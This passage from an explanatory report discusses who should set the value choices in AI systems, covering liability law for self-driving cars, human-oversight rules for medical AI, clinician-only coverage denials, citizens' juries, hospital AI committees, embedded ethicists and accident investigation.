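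A company that pays for a car's mistakes has good reason to keep control of its settings. It won't want an owner to turn an ethical knob towards selfishness if the family of an injured pedestrian can then sue the company. Liability law can therefore take a decision away from owners even if no statute mentions it. At Level 3, the driver and the manufacturer may both be liable, for instance if the system alerts the driver to take over too late, and some carmakers have withdrawn from Level 3 because of this risk.

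Liability also influences what makers decide. American courts often judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In a famous formula from 1947, Judge Learned Hand treated a defendant as careless if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss.

Suppose that slowing down beside parked vans would cost a robotaxi company $2 million a year and prevent one death every two years. If a death costs the company $10 million, slowing down would save it an average of $5 million a year and so pay for itself. If a death costs $3 million, slowing down would save only $1.5 million a year, which is less than it costs.

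Compensation for a death often depends partly on lost earnings, so a company that considered only its own payouts would make its vehicles drive more carefully among high earners than near a care home. German and EU rules forbid weighing lives by personal characteristics in an emergency, but a company could produce a similar effect in ordinary driving by setting lower speeds where payouts would be higher. Regulators could prevent this by requiring the same precautions in every district.

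Legislators can divide responsibility in different ways. Britain's Act makes an authorised company responsible for how the car drives and generally protects the person inside, who still may not use a phone, from prosecution for the system's driving. British insurers pay the victim first, then recover the money from whoever was at fault. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable to victims even when not at fault. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the state considers these notices when it decides on permits. The SELF DRIVE Act would leave liability to the courts and the states.

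### Rules for the code

Most traffic law addresses drivers. Lando Kirchmair, a legal scholar, argues that rules for self-driving cars must address the code. A court can excuse a driver who had only a second to react, but that excuse does not apply to software that somebody wrote or trained months earlier. A judgment after a crash also comes too late to guide the programmer, who had to decide how much weight to give a cyclist's risk before the first car left the factory.

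The German law partly meets this demand, since an engineer can follow its ban on using personal characteristics by leaving age out of the program. The phrase "no unreasonable risk" gives an engineer much less guidance. But a rule that covers only code can be too narrow, because a company could remove age from its software and still use sensors that detect children less reliably than adults. The law should therefore cover results too.

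End-to-end systems may have no explicit weight for cyclists to regulate, so a rule would have to specify how the car behaves in certain tests, as NHTSA plans to do. Lütge and colleagues propose letting a designated body in each country examine the car's code and data after a fatal crash. That could at least show whether a bad outcome came from an error or from a setting somebody chose.

### Human oversight in medicine

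The World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health is the broadest of the medical texts. Experts appointed by the organisation spent two years on it and settled on six principles in 2021. The first is to protect autonomy, meaning that people should stay in control of medical decisions. The others concern well-being and safety, transparency, accountability, equity, and systems that respond to real needs and can be sustained. Like the four principles of medical ethics, they can conflict. For example, a patient may want an intensive care bed that should go to someone else on grounds of equity. Governments and hospitals have to decide how to resolve such conflicts.

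The EU's AI Act turns one part of this into a legal duty. High-risk systems, which include many medical devices, must allow effective human oversight. Where appropriate, the person in charge must be able to do these things:

- understand what the system can and can't do
- stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse that output
- stop the system

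The developer has to build in the means for this, and the hospital has to assign people with the training and authority to do it. A doctor should therefore be able to overrule software that recommends biopsies. But the duty doesn't settle who chooses the threshold for recommending one. The developer has to judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable, and under EU medical device law it must weigh them against the benefits to patients. A threshold of 0.1 could satisfy both laws even if no one asked the father of school-age children what he wants.

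Hospitals will also have to wait for this protection, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive fields and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act largely leaves cars to the vehicle approval rules, so its oversight duty doesn't directly apply to them.

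The details depend heavily on technical standards. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 studies and collects 261 problems and 113 recommendations from them. Sixty-two of the studies reported problems with the legal framework, such as that the AI Act and the device rules approach risk management differently. Companies normally prove that they comply with EU law by following harmonised standards, but none exist yet for medical AI, so some companies use American guidance instead.

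Some of the studies also criticize the strong influence of lobbying on how such standards develop. This is a serious concern because a committee that sets acceptable error rates could settle a moral question in what looks like a technical document. Semedo and colleagues describe a split in responsibility, in which a developer answers for an algorithm but not for the medical task it performs. In the hospital example, the developer might answer for the accuracy of a risk score while nobody answers for using it to refuse beds.

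### The FDA and clinical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration weighs a device's probable benefits against its probable risks. It can reject a system that misses too many cases, but the maker usually proposes the threshold.

Some software is exempt from this review. Under a 2016 law, software that only advises clinicians isn't a medical device if, among other conditions, they can review the basis for its advice and don't have to rely mainly on it. The software also must not analyse medical images, so the skin-cancer tool wouldn't qualify. The exemption leaves the final decision to clinicians, but it depends on them having time to check the advice.

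In January 2026 the agency relaxed its guidance on such software. It had expected exempt software to offer a list of options instead of a single recommendation. It now says it generally won't enforce the device rules against software that recommends only one option, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This avoids padding the list with options no doctor would choose, but the developer now has to judge when only one option is appropriate. For a dying patient, that judgment could leave out comfort care.

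Makers can also agree on certain changes to an AI device with the agency in advance. A company describes how it will update a model and test the result, and once the agency agrees, it can make the update without applying again. In principle, a hospital or patient group could ask for such a plan to include an adjustable threshold, but makers don't have to offer one.

### Coverage decisions reserved for clinicians

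Some American states require a clinician, rather than an insurer's software, to make decisions to deny care. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional can deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer's software must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, not rely solely on group data. In the earlier example of five patients with the same fracture, the insurer couldn't stop paying for all of them after 18 days just because that was the average.

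Texas, Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska passed related laws in 2025. Most restrict the use of software to deny care but let it approve requests. That seems sensible, because a wrongful denial can harm a patient, while a wrongful approval mainly costs the insurer money.

Federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, so California's law would not have protected the patients in the nH Predict lawsuit. Federal rules do require a physician or other suitable professional to review denials made on medical grounds, and in 2024 the government told insurers that an algorithm can't replace a decision based on the individual patient.

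The laws give the decision to clinicians who often work for the insurer. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors rejected claims in an average of 1.2 seconds each. If doctors can decide that quickly, a law that only requires a doctor's decision changes little. Arizona's law is stronger on this point because it requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgement. A state could go further by making insurers report how long reviews take and how often their doctors disagree with the software.

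### What "unreasonable" leaves open

The standard of "no unreasonable risk" requires someone to judge what is reasonable, which engineers can't settle by measurement alone. The EU's original definition compared total risk with that of human drivers and ignored how the risk was divided. Under the UN rules, the maker argues in its safety case that its system's remaining risk is reasonable, and an authority accepts or rejects the argument. The public may never learn how much risk either of them considered reasonable.

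Defenders of the approach can reply that nobody could write a rule for every meeting between a car, a cyclist and a lorry. A fixed number might also suit one design and be outdated for the next. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), welcomes uniform, technology-neutral rules because differing national approaches have confused developers and given them extra work. Countries that disagree about dilemmas can still agree that makers must test their cars, record what happens and report it. The FIA supports the new rules as the beginning of a framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

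The reply justifies leaving the details open, but not hiding how makers fill them in. A regulator could accept a flexible safety case and still require the maker to publish its main value choices, such as its braking threshold and how it weighs delay against risk. It could also require separate estimates of the risk to passengers, pedestrians and cyclists. The car that saved 18 passengers and killed ten more pedestrians would then fail, or its maker would at least have to defend that result publicly.

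Separate estimates would be hard to prove before release. Even 50 million miles of driving were not enough for the independent study of Waymo's cars to establish whether they hit cyclists more or less often than human drivers do. Near misses are more common than crashes and could give an earlier warning. A European Commission study listed by GlobalAutoRegs used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. If you picked one crash and one normal drive at random and compared them by distance to the vehicle ahead, the crash would rank as more dangerous about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883).

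That measure may work less well for a pedestrian who steps out from the side, so regulators would need other measures. But they could start recording near misses for each group as soon as a car was on the road. If cyclists had more near misses than before, a regulator could ask the maker to change how its cars overtake without waiting for enough cyclists to be hurt.

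## Ethics committees, citizens' panels and outside review

A regulator that counts near misses still has to decide how many of them cyclists should have to tolerate. Several proposals would share such decisions with residents chosen by lottery, hospital committees, ethicists who work alongside engineers, and independent investigators. Most of these groups can only advise, so their influence depends on whether anyone with authority acts on their advice.

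### How a citizens' jury works

A citizens' jury usually has about 12 to 24 members, who spend three to five days on one policy question, according to *Do consumer voices in health‐care citizens’ juries matter?* Jurors question expert witnesses, discuss the evidence with a facilitator's help, and then reach a consensus or vote.

Organisers of citizens' panels often combine random selection with quotas. For a 2023 jury on AI in Australian healthcare, a recruitment agency wrote to 6,000 randomly chosen households (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024, *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*). Only 109 eligible people volunteered. From these, the agency chose 30 who together resembled the population in gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence.

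Quotas matter in such a small group. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people make up about 3.2% of Australians, so a simple lottery for 30 places would select none of them about 38% of the time. The jury had one Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander member. But quotas can't correct for differences between people who volunteer and those who ignore the invitation, and Carter and colleagues accept that their jurors may have been more civic-minded than most Australians.

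### Accuracy against explanation

Two citizens' juries met in England in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, to discuss whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes them less accurate. Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*). Most jurors had answered an advertisement on a job website. The organisers chose the jurors from 451 applicants to match England's population and the public's existing views on automated decisions.

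The jurors compared three imaginary systems in four settings. The table shows how all 36 voted.

| Setting | Full explanation, less accurate than a human expert | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, more accurate than an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
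| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought accuracy would save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". In the other two cases, jurors thought an explanation could help people do better next time.

The jurors had no option to choose a system that was both highly accurate and explainable, just as the Moral Machine had no option to treat people equally. Van der Veer and colleagues note that simple models are sometimes as accurate as complicated ones, in which case there is no need to sacrifice accuracy or explainability. The votes show what these jurors preferred when they had to choose, but a hospital shouldn't use them to excuse a supplier that never tried to build an explainable system.

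The witnesses may also have affected the result. In the medical cases, they included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other cases, jurors heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from the people the systems would assess.

The two juries saw the same evidence but disagreed about recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose the system with a partial explanation, while the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems. One jury's verdict is therefore a weak basis for a national rule on a divisive question. The medical verdicts are more convincing because both juries reached them.

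The results informed guidance from Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. In it, they advise organisations to consider the context when explaining AI decisions.

### The Australian jury

The Australian jurors discussed when, if ever, health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The process lasted 18 days, mostly online, and ended with a three-day meeting in Sydney. Jurors watched videos by four experts, sent them questions, and then wrote recommendations in their own words. A recommendation needed the support of at least 24 jurors. Two jurors fell ill before the meeting, and the remaining 28 agreed on 15 recommendations, 13 of them unanimously.

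They wanted a national charter for AI in healthcare, managed by an independent body whose chair has no ties to the health system or investors. They also wanted training for health workers, mandatory reporting of harm and misuse, and guidelines that let patients refuse AI. A system would have to perform at least as well as current practice before it could be approved.

This last recommendation leaves the decision threshold open, because the jurors didn't say how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy. The jury could have recommended a ratio, but it was asked a very broad question, and nearly a third of its members already felt short of time.

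The University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens' Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare* lists two results of the jury, a 12-member consumer panel on AI and an invitation for Stacy Carter, who led the jury, to join a state health taskforce to help put the recommendations into practice. These give the jury's ideas a route into policy, but they don't oblige any government to adopt the charter.

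### Considered verdicts and first answers

Deliberation is supposed to produce better-informed opinions, and the Australian organisers tried to measure this with questionnaires during the process. Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* that the share of jurors who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86%, and that support for AI also rose.

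The jurors rated their own knowledge. There was also no comparison group, so the rise in support could have come from the discussion, the videos or the enthusiasm of the people they met. Organisers could separate the effect of the videos from the other two by randomly assigning some volunteers to watch the same videos at home without meeting anyone.

Before the English juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as accuracy improved. Most later chose the most accurate system in the medical cases, even though it explained nothing. These answers don't measure a change of opinion, because the first question was about removing people from decisions and the later one was about explanations. Someone could accept an unexplained kidney match and still want a doctor to be in charge. Frost, Aquino and colleagues found in *Understanding Public Judgements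 on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that Australians in separate discussion groups opposed AI that takes decision-making authority away from health professionals.

### Panels on self-driving vehicles

Between October and December 2018, more than 150 people in five British towns and cities took part in a government dialogue on self-driving vehicles. Each group attended three workshops, and some participants tried the technology. The Department for Transport's evaluation, *CAV Public Acceptability Dialogue* (2019), records that participants raised new concerns about whether people could afford the vehicles and challenged the assumption that older people would trust the technology less than younger people would.

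The government used the results mainly to improve how it communicates about the vehicles and to support a request for funding. The evaluators thought the dialogue could have had more effect if its organisers had involved more policymakers early and linked it more closely to the decisions those policymakers faced.

A more recent project did focus on a particular decision, namely how ministers should define Britain's "careful and competent" driver. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. Participants wanted the government to set the standard and an independent body to check it, and they distrusted safety information directly from manufacturers.

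Many of the drivers thought most people already drive carefully and competently, while many non-drivers said they feel unsafe on the road. If the two groups had voted together, the drivers might have chosen a standard that disappointed the non-drivers.

Participants broadly accepted the phrase once they understood it to mean better than the average driver, so their first reaction was partly a response to unclear wording. The government can claim their support only if it keeps to that meaning and doesn't settle for average driving. A public consultation on safety standards closed on 9 September 2026, according to *The UK government wants your views on self-driving technology (probably)* (Burnett, 2026).

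### Hospital AI committees

A standing hospital committee can inspect every piece of software the hospital wants to buy, which a citizens' jury can't do. Its members are typically doctors, nurses, data specialists, managers and lawyers, sometimes with a patient. If the hospital's managers give it enough authority, the committee can refuse a purchase, demand a trial on local patients, or have a system switched off. It usually can't rewrite a supplier's model, though it may be able to insist on a different threshold.

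The Australian recommendations by Carter and colleagues suggest what such a committee should check. They list performance and bias among local patients before the hospital buys a system, and monitoring afterwards. A good average can hide poor performance in a minority group. For example, a tool that finds 90 of 100 cancers in a local trial might find 85 of the 90 in the majority group but only five of the ten in a minority group.

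A committee can't be sure of the second figure either. When a tool detects five cases out of ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Unless small hospitals pool their results, their committees may approve tools they can't properly check.

Adding ethicists helps, but it won't produce a single expert answer. *Machine Ethics*, by Winfield, Michael and colleagues, describes a test of GenEth, a program that helps ethicists find principles. Five ethicists judged the program's decisions, and agreement ranged from 75% to 100%. They disagreed most about whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try to change the patient's mind. A hospital that lets its ethicists settle that question for a reminder robot is therefore choosing which ethicists' views the robot will follow.

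It also matters who employs the committee. UnitedHealthcare's internal committee tentatively approved a model that increased denials, which became public only through a Senate investigation. A hospital has different incentives from an insurer, but its committee also works for the organisation that pays for the beds. Publishing each decision, with the threshold and the reasons for it, would let patients' groups object before the software affects anyone.

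### Ethics inside the design team

By the time a hospital committee sees a product, its designers have already made many of the moral choices. In "embedded ethics", an ethicist works regularly with the developers to influence those choices earlier. Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, propose that developers also learn to deliberate for themselves. They doubt that a code of conduct is enough, because its values are too abstract to guide a particular choice. They cite an experiment in which telling people to consider a well-known code of conduct for computing had no observed effect on their decisions.

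Their main example is a robot that cares for elderly people. It involves decisions at four levels:

1. Society decides whether robots should care for elderly people at all.
2. A company's managers decide whether to build one and how it will make money.
3. A project team decides what it will do, such as assisting human carers or working without them.
4. Developers decide how to build those features.

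Deliberation takes place mainly at the fourth level. The team lists several ways to meet a requirement, compares them ethically as well as technically, and picks one that still meets the business goals. Suppose the robot must communicate with a patient by video. The developers could store the recordings, store them in a form that protects the patient's privacy, or design the robot to work without storing them. The last option protects privacy best, but it may leave no evidence if the robot later hurts someone, so the team has to weigh one of the patient's interests against another.

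By then, the employer has decided that the robot will exist and use video. Gogoll and colleagues say that a developer who notices an overlooked problem at a higher level has a duty to raise it, but managers still decide what to do about it. At Uber, an ethicist on the software team might have questioned the one-second pause before braking, but the team probably would not have controlled the decision to put one employee in each test car instead of two.

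Embedded ethics is useful for companies that want to behave well but is a fairly weak check on those that don't. An ethicist who could report to a regulator without the employer's permission would have more influence, although managers might then exclude them from meetings.

### Audits and accident investigations

Outside reviewers don't depend on the company in the same way. An independent audit checks a system against a standard, ideally before anyone gets hurt. Participants in the British workshops put the most trust in independent certification and audits, and in safety data from real roads.

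An auditor that the maker chooses and pays may hope to be hired again, so having a regulator pick the auditor and charge the maker would be safer. The auditor also needs access to the program itself. An auditor limited to employees' documents, as the patients' lawyers are in the nH Predict lawsuit, could learn what managers intended but could not test how the program treats similar patients.

In aviation, accident investigators look for the causes of a crash without deciding who is legally to blame, and publish their findings so that other companies can avoid the same mistake. The NTSB investigated the Tempe crash in the same way. The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them. Even so, its report made public Uber's decision to delay braking, which a court case about the employee behind the wheel might never have revealed.

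The NTSB could do this only because Uber's car had kept detailed records. Winfield and Marina Jirotka have proposed fitting robots with an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would record what the machine sensed, what it decided and, where possible, why.

Suppose a car passes too close to a cyclist and knocks her off. The crash would look the same to a bystander whether the car never detected her or predicted the danger correctly and passed anyway to avoid a delay. Investigators would need the car's record to tell which happened. In the first case, the engineers need to improve its sensors. In the second, someone has to change the weight it gives to delay.

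Investigators would learn less from the recorder in an end-to-end system, which may not calculate separate scores for safety and delay. They could replay the sensor data with small changes, such as a slower cyclist or a wider road, and see when the car behaves differently. In a patient's home, the recorder would also capture private conversations, so somebody has to decide who may open it and how long to keep the data.

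Many medical harms are never investigated because nobody notices them, as with the patients whom the cost-predicting algorithm ranked too low. A hospital could look for such cases by regularly having doctors read the files of patients just below the cut-off, without letting the doctors see the scores.

### Slow, captured or ignored

Panels are slow and expensive. The Australian organisers paid each juror $1,015, or about $30,000 in total, not counting travel, hotels and staff. Sullivan and Pointon (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, reply that even a one-day jury can give useful results if the question is well defined. Greater Manchester's transport authority held a one-day event on driverless vehicles in 2019, described in Involve's *Citizens’ Conversation on Driverless Vehicles*. One panel's decision could also cover many products. For example, a panel could decide how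 much delay is acceptable to protect a cyclist, and regulators could apply the answer to every maker until the technology or public opinion changed.

Capture is harder to prevent, because whoever writes the question and picks the witnesses can influence the verdict without speaking to a juror. The four experts who briefed the Australian jury were also on the research team. Frost and colleagues, most of whom helped run the jury, admit that they never published the names of its expert advisers or told jurors who had chosen the evidence. The English organisers had an independent panel check their materials for bias and kept the people who ran the juries out of the qualitative analysis. A carmaker running its own panel would have much more to gain from a slanted question, so it should face stricter rules.

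None of the panels described here could make binding decisions. There is a reasonable case for that, since voters didn't elect the jurors and can't remove them. But a government that can ignore a panel without comment may use it mainly for publicity. It could instead promise to respond publicly to each recommendation by a fixed date and explain any rejections. The Australian radiologists' college promised the jury a public response, though a regulator's promise would matter more because regulators can change the rules.

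Experts on mixed committees can also outvote the people at risk. The German commission included carmakers but no pedestrians' or cyclists' group, and adding one pedestrian would have changed the discussion more than the vote. The Australian organisers avoided this problem by keeping clinicians and AI developers off the jury and using experts only as witnesses. A hospital committee can't exclude experts, because it needs their knowledge to judge the software. It could require its patient members' consent before raising the threshold for offering a treatment, but then two or three people could block a change that would free beds for many others.
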